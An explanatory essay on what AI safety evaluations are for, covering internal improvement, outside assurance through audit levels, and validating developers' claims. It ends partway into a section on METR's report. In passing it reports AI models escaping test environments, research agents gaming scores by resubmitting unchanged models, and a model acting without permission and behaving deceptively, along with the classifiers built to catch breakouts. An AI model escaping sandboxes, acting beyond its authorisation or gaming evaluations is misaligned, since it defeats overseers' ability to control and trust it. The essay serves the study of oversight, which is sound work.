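# What AI safety evaluations are for: improving systems, assuring outsiders and testing claims of trustworthiness

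## What an evaluation is and the three purposes it is given

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test or review of an AI system, the safeguards around it, or the practices of the company that built it (the developer). Evaluators judge the results against a question they stated beforehand. That question can be narrow (will this chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent?) or broad (does this company have a working procedure for noticing dangerous behaviour and fixing it?). The developer usually runs the first evaluations, and government institutes, contracted firms and academic researchers run others.

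Evaluations are unusually important in AI because nobody can predict a large model's behaviour from its design. Engineers train the model on a large amount of data and then have to find out what it does. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of how companies and governments evaluate such models, contrasts them with aircraft and medicines, where strong theory lets people argue that a safety test's results hold beyond the cases tested. AI has no such theory yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) makes the similar point that engineers cannot in general prove mathematically that a large model meets its specification, and that evaluators will often find tendencies and likelihoods rather than certainties.

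### Models, systems and companies

An evaluator has to decide what to test, because "the AI" can mean a model or the system that contains it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published a report on AI accountability in March 2024. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines a model as the component of a system that computes outputs from inputs. People use the whole system, which consists of the model and whatever the developer has put around it, such as filters that block certain answers, standing instructions, or connections to a search engine.

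An evaluation's result covers only what was tested. A developer might test the bare model to learn what it could do if every filter failed, and test the finished product to learn what a member of the public can get out of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even a small later change, such as a customer training the model further on its own data, can shift the behaviour unpredictably and override safety features. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its system is secure but examines only the model. Its findings would not show whether the system is secure, because they would leave out the servers and software on which the model runs.

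An evaluator can also examine the company instead of the system. Commenters asked the NTIA for reviews of how developers assess risk, where their training data comes from, how they report incidents, and whether a human can step in when the system goes wrong. The accounting firm Ernst & Young argued in its letter to the agency, EY (2023), that this kind of governance was the part of AI that could most readily be measured and verified at the time, because methods for measuring the systems themselves were still immature. An accounting firm might be expected to favor this view, but NIST's caution independently supports the point about immature methods.

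### The main forms

An explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety evaluations by what they observe. In some, evaluators examine only the model's outputs to test whether it has a particular capability. In others, they observe people using the model to test whether it helps them, particularly those with bad intentions.

The most common way to examine a model's outputs is with an automated test set, or benchmark, which has a fixed list of questions and a fixed grading method. Anyone can quickly rerun a benchmark on a different model and compare the results. Evaluators use GPQA and WMDP, for example, to measure how much chemistry and biology knowledge a chatbot can provide. Benchmark scores mean less if the questions were in the model's training data.

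In red-teaming, people try to talk a system past its safeguards or push it into behaviour its makers did not foresee. The term covers at least two different exercises, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group. A company that has not decided which it wants may well run the wrong one. The first is meant to discover harms nobody has thought of, and needs a broad mix of testers who are free to try whatever they like. The second is meant to find out whether a particular safeguard holds, and is better done by specialists who know the behaviour they are trying to provoke, perhaps with a strict protocol for counting how often they succeed.

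Human trials, usually called uplift studies, compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who attempt it without. They address the question of real harm more directly, but they are hard to run well. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in which differences in participants' expertise explained more of the variation in the quality of their plans than access to a language model did. Nobody in such a study carries out an attack, so researchers measure a proxy, such as the time a plan takes or the soundness of a protocol, and someone then has to judge how well it represents the actual danger.

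Some evaluations review documents and processes instead of running experiments. The evaluator reads records, interviews staff, and checks whether the company did what its own rules or an outside standard required. NIST treats testing as one of many evaluation methods. A test follows a strictly defined, repeatable procedure to measure a specific characteristic, while an evaluation can also rest on interviews, surveys or expert judgement.

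### Evaluation, audit and assurance

Bogen observes that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. The NTIA distinguishes them more clearly, using "evaluation" as the umbrella term. It reserves "audit" for independent evaluations against transparent criteria, although companies do speak of auditing themselves. Evaluations can produce assurance, which is "justified confidence" that a system operates in a trustworthy way and as its makers claim.

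Assurance is the justified confidence that other people gain from an evaluation when the work was good and they have reason to believe it. A developer that tests its model thoroughly but tells nobody has assured no one outside the company. If a developer instead publishes a glowing review by a compliant auditor, it may create a lot of confidence, but that confidence would be unjustified.

Accountants also grade assurance, so a company's announcement that it "passed an audit" may not make clear how much assurance the auditor gave. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents auditors of US public companies, explained the grades in its letter to the NTIA. In an examination, which gives reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion on whether the company's information meets the criteria in all material respects. In a review, which gives limited assurance, the auditor does substantially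 less work and concludes only on whether the information needs any material modification to meet the criteria. Both require suitable criteria, meaning a standard to measure against, so a lack of AI safety standards could prevent either kind of engagement from starting.

In engineering, verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. When the NTIA writes of "validating" a claim, however, it simply means finding out whether the claim is true.

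### The NTIA's list

The agency's three purposes came out of a public consultation. Its request for comment, published in April 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), already drew the distinctions in its questions. In one, the agency asked whether audits and assessments were valuable mostly for promoting trust among outsiders or for changing a company's internal processes. In another, it noted that an audit might verify a claim, verify compliance with the law, or assure people that a system met voluntary goals. The agency received more than 1,440 comments, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). About 1,250 were from individuals and about 175 from organisations, nearly half of which were in industry.

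In NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a short section of the final report, the agency set out what evaluations of AI systems are useful for:

- improving a company's internal processes and governance;
- assuring people outside the company that its systems are trustworthy;
- validating claims of trustworthiness.

The agency was considering all kinds of AI, including hiring software and chatbots, and its use of "trustworthy" covered accuracy, fairness and privacy as well as safety. The list also fits safety evaluations fairly well.

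The NTIA cited Ernst & Young (EY) and the Center for Audit Quality in support of internal improvement. EY answered the consultation's question with "both", saying that verification promotes trust among customers and the public and also exposes weak points in a company's processes so that managers can strengthen them. The Center for Audit Quality said that before an outsider can check a company's information, management has to build processes and controls that produce checkable information, and that this work raises standards inside the company. But the sentence the NTIA quoted from the Center comes from the middle of an argument for assuring outsiders, which goes on to name the reliability of what companies report externally as the "ultimate benefit" of independent assurance.

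The NTIA cited comments from Unlearn.AI, the Responsible AI Institute and Intel on assurance. On the validation of claims, it cited Trail of Bits, a software security auditor, and the accounting firm PwC. Trail of Bits (2023), summarizing its own comment, said that an auditor must measure a system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do in a defined setting, not against narrow benchmarks. PwC proposed a two-step procedure, which the NTIA quotes, in which a company's management asserts that the company complies with a standard for trustworthy AI and a third party then provides assurance on that assertion.

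PwC's procedure serves two of the purposes at once, and it is not the only example. Trail of Bits also wanted independent bodies to carry out assessments so that the public could trust the results, which is an argument about assurance. The NTIA wrote that assurance should let others judge whether a developer has substantiated its claims, whether the system meets baseline criteria, or both. By that definition, validating claims is one route to assurance. It still deserves separate treatment, because checking a developer's claims is a different task from applying criteria that don't depend on them, and because NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) states that an audit should at least be able to check claims.

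Of the seven commenters the NTIA named for the three purposes, the Center for Audit Quality represents auditors, and Ernst & Young, PwC and Trail of Bits sell audits or assessments. They may still be right, but a list drawn from such letters may lean towards purposes that a client would pay for. Bogen sorts the goals differently, into informing people about a system, evaluating whether it is adequate, communicating the findings, and changing how companies behave. The NTIA's list covers changing behaviour only where the company wants to improve. Bogen remarks that nearly everyone who calls for assessments assumes they will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks that assessments find, but that people disagree sharply about how. Elsewhere in its report, the NTIA addresses this by treating evaluations as inputs that regulators, courts and markets may act on.

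An evaluation's purpose depends on how its result is used, not on who carries it out. In one of EY's examples, a company worries that it has chosen the wrong kind of model and hires an academic to investigate and report to management. The academic is an outsider, but the evaluation is entirely for internal improvement. Conversely, an internal evaluation can serve outsiders. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes that a company's self-assessment can become the main thing an independent evaluator examines, provided the company shares it. Improvement leads to a change in the system or the company, assurance leads to an outsider's decision about whether to rely on the system, and validating a claim leads to a judgment about whether the claim is true.

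### Three hundred requests

Take an invented case. A developer sends its model 300 requests for harmful help, and none of them gets a harmful answer.

An engineer on the developer's safety team would want the transcripts more than the score. If the model gave no harmful answers, she would have no failures to fix, so she would look for near misses, check whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests, and write harder requests for the next round. A customer, such as a bank that plans to use the model on its help line, wants to know whether it can rely on the score. It would ask whether the developer tested the version the bank will receive, who chose the requests, and whether anyone who does not profit from the sale has checked the answers. A regulator would want a claim it can hold the developer to. "The model gave no harmful answer to these 300 requests" is a much narrower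 claim than "the model does not give harmful answers", and 300 clean results leave the broader claim uncertain by an amount that anyone can calculate.

People who work on evaluations disagree about which of these readers evaluations should mainly serve. Some value them chiefly as a tool for developers, since the developer is the one who can fix a fault. Others think it matters more to give outsiders grounds for relying on systems they cannot inspect. A third group, more modestly, thinks evaluations work best when they test claims specific enough for evidence to show them false. Sceptics of all three views deny that passing a test can show a system is safe, whoever reads the result. The disagreement affects practical questions, including whether the same test can be used both to improve a system and to assure outsiders about it, and who should evaluate, with what access and at whose expense.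 It also bears on how outsiders can challenge a developer's published safety claim, and on what regulators and courts do with the results.

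## The case for evaluation as a developer's tool for improvement

People who value evaluation mainly as a development tool point out that the safety engineer reading her 300 transcripts, unlike the bank or the regulator, can change the model. The developer also has the training data and the logs of real use, so its engineers can try to trace a bad answer to a cause. On this view, a test is most useful when the result quickly reaches someone who can act on it, and it can be very useful even if nobody outside the company sees it.

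### From a suspected fault to a decision

For example, complaints or an odd transcript from a red-teamer might first lead a developer to suspect that a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users who are wrong. To test this, the team could collect 500 factual questions, have a simulated user confidently state a wrong answer to each, and count how often the model agrees.

A high count shows that the fault is real but doesn't explain it, so the engineers ask the same questions again without the user's opinion. If the model still gets them wrong, it probably lacks the knowledge to answer them, and training it to hold its position would only make it persist in wrong answers. If it now answers correctly, pressure from the user is causing the errors, and the engineers can look for the reason the model gives in to it. The people who graded answers during training may have preferred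 agreeable ones, or the product's standing instructions may tell the model to be accommodating.

The repair depends on the cause. Engineers can rewrite a standing instruction in an afternoon. Changing the training data or method takes longer but alters the model itself. Sometimes they put a safeguard around the model instead, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in August 2026. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests, and that Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks. The company resumed testing after adding a classifier, an automatic filter that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks them and alerts a human.

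After the repair, the team tests the model again, using new questions in case it has just learned the old ones. The team also has to look for faults that the repair introduced, since a model that has learned never to give in may start contradicting users who are right. Then somebody decides whether to release the model, repeat the process or hold it back.

### Evidence that developers use the loop, and that it works

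For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. Four participants worked in industry at the time and one in academia, and their work covered topics including mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviewers asked how they used benchmarks, how they could tell when a benchmark no longer measured what its makers intended, and what would prompt an update.

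The participants from industry said their companies needed safety evaluations to make consequential decisions. For those decisions they described using red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, all of which they could keep adapting. They did not use published benchmarks, even though they had built some. Four of the five had never updated their benchmark after publishing it and had no plans to. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never found out whether any developer had adopted it. The fifth updated his regularly because he assumed that published questions soon end up in training data and no longer work as a test.

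These answers fit the improvement view well, because engineers can learn little about what users did last week from a fixed list of questions. But Li and colleagues recruited their five participants through their own contacts and social media, so the interviews can't establish how common the practice is. The participants were also describing their own work, and companies rarely let outsiders examine their internal tests. The interviews are evidence of what some developers find useful, but much weaker evidence that their internal evaluations make systems safer.

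*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran most of the loop of training and evaluation. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models powered the agents. The researchers chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and assigned each to a team of five agents working on a small, openly available model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and they never saw the test questions.

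A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. If the original model scored 0.6 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, and the retrained model scored 0.8, the method's score was (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that measurably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

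For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the original model on a further benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly persisted under Petri, an automated auditor that uses open-ended conversations to try to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a developer that retests with a single familiar test could easily mistake a narrow gain for a general one.

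Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, as the paper acknowledges, because each researcher had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

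In an early trial on a much stronger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers used Petri instead of public benchmarks because companies already deploy such models as agents, a reason close to what industry participants told Li and colleagues. However, Sonnet 5 also used Petri scores to choose its improvements, so the 65% is not an independent result. The trial leaves open whether a developer needs separate tests for improving a system and for vouching for it.

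The larger limit is that the loop needs a test to start from. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have no test to improve on when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when people cannot reliably judge the answer to a research task, automated work could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe system. The ten-fault study is good evidence that testing leads to repair when a fault is known and measurable, but it has little bearing on faults nobody has thought to measure.

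### What a test is worth

Testing also helps when nobody can repair the fault, because the developer can still hold the model back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault. Releasing it gains 10 if it is sound and loses 100 if it is faulty, and holding it back gains 0. Without a test, releasing it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so holding it back is better.

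Now add a test that catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would look like this:

| | Sound models | Faulty models |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes the model | 855 | 20 |
| Test flags the model | 45 | 80 |

If the company releases only the 875 models that pass, it gains 855 × 10 and loses 20 × 100. That leaves 6,550, or 6.55 per model tested. The best choice without the test was worth 0, so the test is worth 6.55, even though it misses a fifth of the faults. A perfect test would be worth 9.

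An outsider who can only accept or refuse the model cannot raise the expected gain above 6.55, but a developer can go back to the 125 flagged models. If it could diagnose and repair each one at a cost of 4, and the repair always worked, it would gain 6 on each, and the overall expected gain would rise to 7.30. Real repairs are less reliable, but the calculation illustrates the improvement view's main point.

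The test's value depends heavily on how much a faulty release would lose. If each one lost 1,000 instead of 100, the 20 faulty models the test missed would lose 20,000, far more than the 8,550 gained from the sound models. The company should then hold the model back even after a pass, so the test would be worth nothing.

The test would also be worth nothing if the company planned to release regardless of the result, because the expected value would be −1 with or without it. The policy researcher David Manheim makes the general point in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information formally has no value if it changes nobody's actions.

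A company could rationally end up in that position. Suppose it bears only 5 of the 100 lost in each faulty release, and the public bears the rest. If it released the 125 flagged models, it would gain 45 × 10 from the sound ones and lose 80 × 5 on the faulty ones, for a profit of 50. Ignoring the flag would then benefit the company, even though the company and the public combined would be worse off. So the case for testing as a developer's tool needs some reason to think that developers do act on bad results.

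OpenAI appears to have done so in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, in remarks quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was also less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Tests for laziness alone would have shown progress, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

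This is about as direct an example as the public record offers of a developer giving up a planned release after its own tests, but the reports give few details. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them. These accounts also don't say what standard the model had to meet or whether OpenAI had set it beforehand. The company was under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken out of test environments that summer, and it might have decided differently on the same results under less scrutiny.

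### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

A company can make a bad result harder to ignore by committing in advance to act on it. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. These set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe how a good framework should work in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The company picks one measure that tracks the risk and another that tracks how well its safeguards perform. If the first reaches a set level, the second must reach a matching level. If the safeguards cannot reach that level, the company should pause development or deployment until they can.

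Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, worked on this if-then principle. If a model could give significant help towards making biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The company activated these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the rule led it to build better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, because staff had to treat the safeguards as a requirement for launch. This is the company's account of its own policy, but it describes specific engineering work that the rule called for.

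Most frameworks are much vaguer than the ideal. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, which does not commit them to taking those steps. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and actual practice could be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may make more sense as tools for a company's internal work on risk than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. Someone who values evaluation mainly for improvement could accept that conclusion.

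### When the company rewrites its own rule

A company can change a rule it wrote for itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the earlier promise not to go ahead with a model if safeguards could not make it safe enough. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular risk reports and public safety goals. The company describes the goals as nonbinding and will grade itself on them.

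Some of Anthropic's reasons concerned competition and politics. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but this mostly had not happened. It also thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. In the policy document, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

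Anthropic's other reason was that the tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

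Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in these unclear cases, but that its uncertainty was a weak argument for anyone else to act. This supports the improvement view, because a developer can act on a suspicion, whereas someone who wants a whole industry to change needs something closer to proof. But when a result is ambiguous, the threshold no longer determines the decision, and managers have to rely on their own judgement, which the threshold was supposed to constrain.

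Holden Karnofsky, who defended the rewrite, had already argued for this kind of flexibility in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and then improves as problems appear. He thought waiting for rigorous rules could take decades, so critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

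An earlier revision of the policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens it. According to Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026), the company reported in October 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It began tracking those gaps, applying the improvement loop to itself. It also lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be true, but the change also means less frequent testing.

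Critics of the 2026 rewrite object less to revision itself than to what is left of a policy when the company can revise any part of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and says that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

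Both sides have a point. In the calculation, a rule adds value only when the company would otherwise release a flagged model. If the company can drop the rule in those cases, it will decide according to its incentives at the time, as it would have without a rule. Anthropic said it was rewriting the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it was not waiving a failed test. But it did remove the part of the policy that would have mattered most when a result was unwelcome.

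Anthropic's conduct since then is mixed evidence. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its nonbinding goals, an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and safeguards, although the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. This shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do with a test result it did not like, because Amodei's essay presented the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard and not as a response to a failed test. In the same essay he called for a law that would let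 regulators block a release, which would take that decision away from the developer.

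## The case for evaluation as assurance to outsiders

A developer that tests its own model and acts on the results has still given outsiders little reason to trust it. People who value evaluation mainly as assurance start from the outsiders' position. If a chatbot on a bank's help line turns out to be unsafe, the bank, its customers and its insurer bear some of the cost, and the government and the developer's investors may too. None of them can see the training data, the failed tests or the unreleased models that the developer's staff use. The developer can see all of this but gains from a favourable report. In the last section's invented example, the developer bore only 5 of the 100 lost in each faulty release, which is a good reason not to make it the only judge of its own tests.

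*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside checks on the leading developers, argues that publishing more information would only partly solve this. A full description of a developer's safeguards against questions about weapons could help people get around them. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where people testing its public products can't reach them. Much of the evidence also takes an expert to interpret. So someone has to examine the systems and the evidence on outsiders' behalf and report back.

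The case for outside evaluation is also economic. If nobody can check whether a model is safe, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one, at lower cost. Customers cannot tell the two apart, so they have no reason to pay for the extra care. A credible outside report would let the careful developer prove its claims and save each buyer from repeating the same investigation. It could also help insurers, some of which have begun to exclude harms from AI because they cannot estimate the risk.

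Brundage and colleagues' starkest example of self-assessment comes from aviation. The US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. Internal surveys found that 39% of respondents felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The case shows that self-certification can fail even in an industry with strict rules and a mature science, but it cannot show that independent auditors would have caught the fault.

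### Three parties and two grades of confidence

Accountants define assurance as involving three parties. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for whatever is being examined. The practitioner is an independent professional who gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The user is anyone who relies on the report, such as a bank, insurer or regulator. However good the practitioner's work is, it is consultancy if they report only to the developer.

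As in PwC's two-step procedure, the responsible party usually makes a statement first and the practitioner then tests it. Brundage and colleagues compare a developer's system card, which reports its evaluations of a model at release, to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls that a financial auditor examines. They also adopt the accounting profession's principle that an auditor's duty to the public comes before its obligations to the client.

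Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and supports a weaker statement. In the case of the 300 requests, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance could state that the developer had reported its results fairly. One giving limited assurance would typically state only that they had found nothing to suggest otherwise. Neither statement is an opinion on whether the model is safe. An auditor who barely looked could truthfully make the limited-assurance statement, so readers need to know how much work the auditor did.

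Readers tend to expect more than this. Financial auditors complain of an "expectations gap" because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while the auditor promised only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* has more than forty contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, so the proposal would expand their own field. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information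 for both tasks. The audit includes the evaluation because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" would easily pass a check of its claims.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). From the second level up, the documents an auditor would read include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What a reader may conclude | What could still escape notice |
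|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Standard tests and a review of documents found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; safety cases, decision records and samples of training logs; staff from several departments | In the areas sampled, the company tested as it described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
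| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; records of computing use; internal messages about safety; anything else the auditor asks for | The conclusion is very likely true, and the auditor would probably notice a material change | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The claim holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

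The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1 it accepts the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 it reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. At AAL-3 it follows major decisions as the company makes them. The idea for AAL-4 comes from the verification of arms-control treaties, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

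They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They also concede that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, so a company's announcement that it has passed one may offer less assurance than the word "audit" suggests.

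The scale is useful because it ties each conclusion to the work behind it, but nobody has calibrated it. The paper describes its levels as preliminary sketches and the costs as very uncertain. It has no record of how often conclusions at AAL-1 later proved wrong, so "limited" and "high" express the authors' judgement of how confident a reader should be. The paper proposes measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same material, which would begin to supply evidence for calibrating the scale.

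### How far current practice falls short

Brundage and colleagues also compared AI assessments as of December 2025 with those in food safety, product testing, aviation, computer security and finance. Outside evaluators of AI rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, whereas certification takes months in aviation and even for some lower-risk consumer products. Most evaluators could query the model only through the interface that ordinary customers use, and could not see how it worked or how the company had trained it.

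AI evaluators usually assessed a model once, and the company might change it soon afterwards. Milk, by contrast, is tested at the farm, at the factory and again through random sampling by regulators, so a later check may catch what an earlier one missed. AI evaluators also looked mainly at models and seldom at how the company made decisions. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them or explaining what they did.

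For readers of the reports, the lack of a common standard may be the most serious gap. An investor can compare the accounts of two companies because accountants prepare and audit them under shared rules. Evaluators of AI differed in their assumptions about who might cause harm, their scoring methods and their criteria for a pass. Two favourable reports on two models might therefore have little in common.

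More money and access would close some of these gaps, but food inspectors also rely on a century of science. An institution can set up similar inspections for AI much faster than it can acquire equivalent knowledge about AI.

### What government and industry bodies say outside testing is for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took the same view of the science in its first year. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and the science as too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. UK AISI still thought independent evaluators could check companies' claims without a conflict of interest, suggest improvements to safeguards, advance the science by trying different approaches to the same problems, and keep governments informed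 about emerging risks.

That last benefit changes the three-party relation, because it makes the government both the practitioner and a user of the results. A minister can learn a lot from the institute's tests even if the public never sees the results, but the bank and its customers would still have to wait for a published report.

UK AISI also set out three tiers of testing that it was working towards. Light, automated tests take a few days and cover many areas, but with low accuracy. If they reveal something worrying, standard tests follow, in which people do one to two weeks of more tailored work. Elevated tests can take several weeks and include trials with human participants. The institute warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. A statement that the government tested a model could therefore refer to anything from a quick screening to weeks of expert work.

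The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop frontier models, holds that third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. It divides them by function:

- In confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from results to conclusions.
- In robustness assessments, the assessor uses methods of its own choosing to see whether the developer's conclusions hold up.
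- In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or extra staff for its internal assessment.

The first two can give outsiders assurance. Supplementation mostly helps improve the system, so a system card that acknowledges an outside laboratory's help does not necessarily report an independent check.

The Forum acknowledges that independent confirmation has limits. Rerunning tests is expensive, and trade secrets may get in the way. A review of methods cannot catch mistakes in how staff ran the tests. An assessor who follows the written argument learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress. Each technique covers some of what the others miss, so readers can learn little from the phrase "independently confirmed" unless they know which technique the assessor used.

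Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that outside assessment should complement internal safety work rather than replace it, but the two disagree about who should decide when it happens. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues want a minimum level of auditing for every frontier developer. The Forum has a point that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do this work well. But the case for assurance rests on the developer's interest in a favourable result, and a developer that chooses when and how closely outsiders look can act on that interest.

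### METR's report on four companies

The fullest worked example so far is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. METR published the report on 19 May 2026 and accepts no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research* page, although some companies have given it access to models and free use of them. The report covers AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with some independence, that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. A test of public products would have missed some of these systems.

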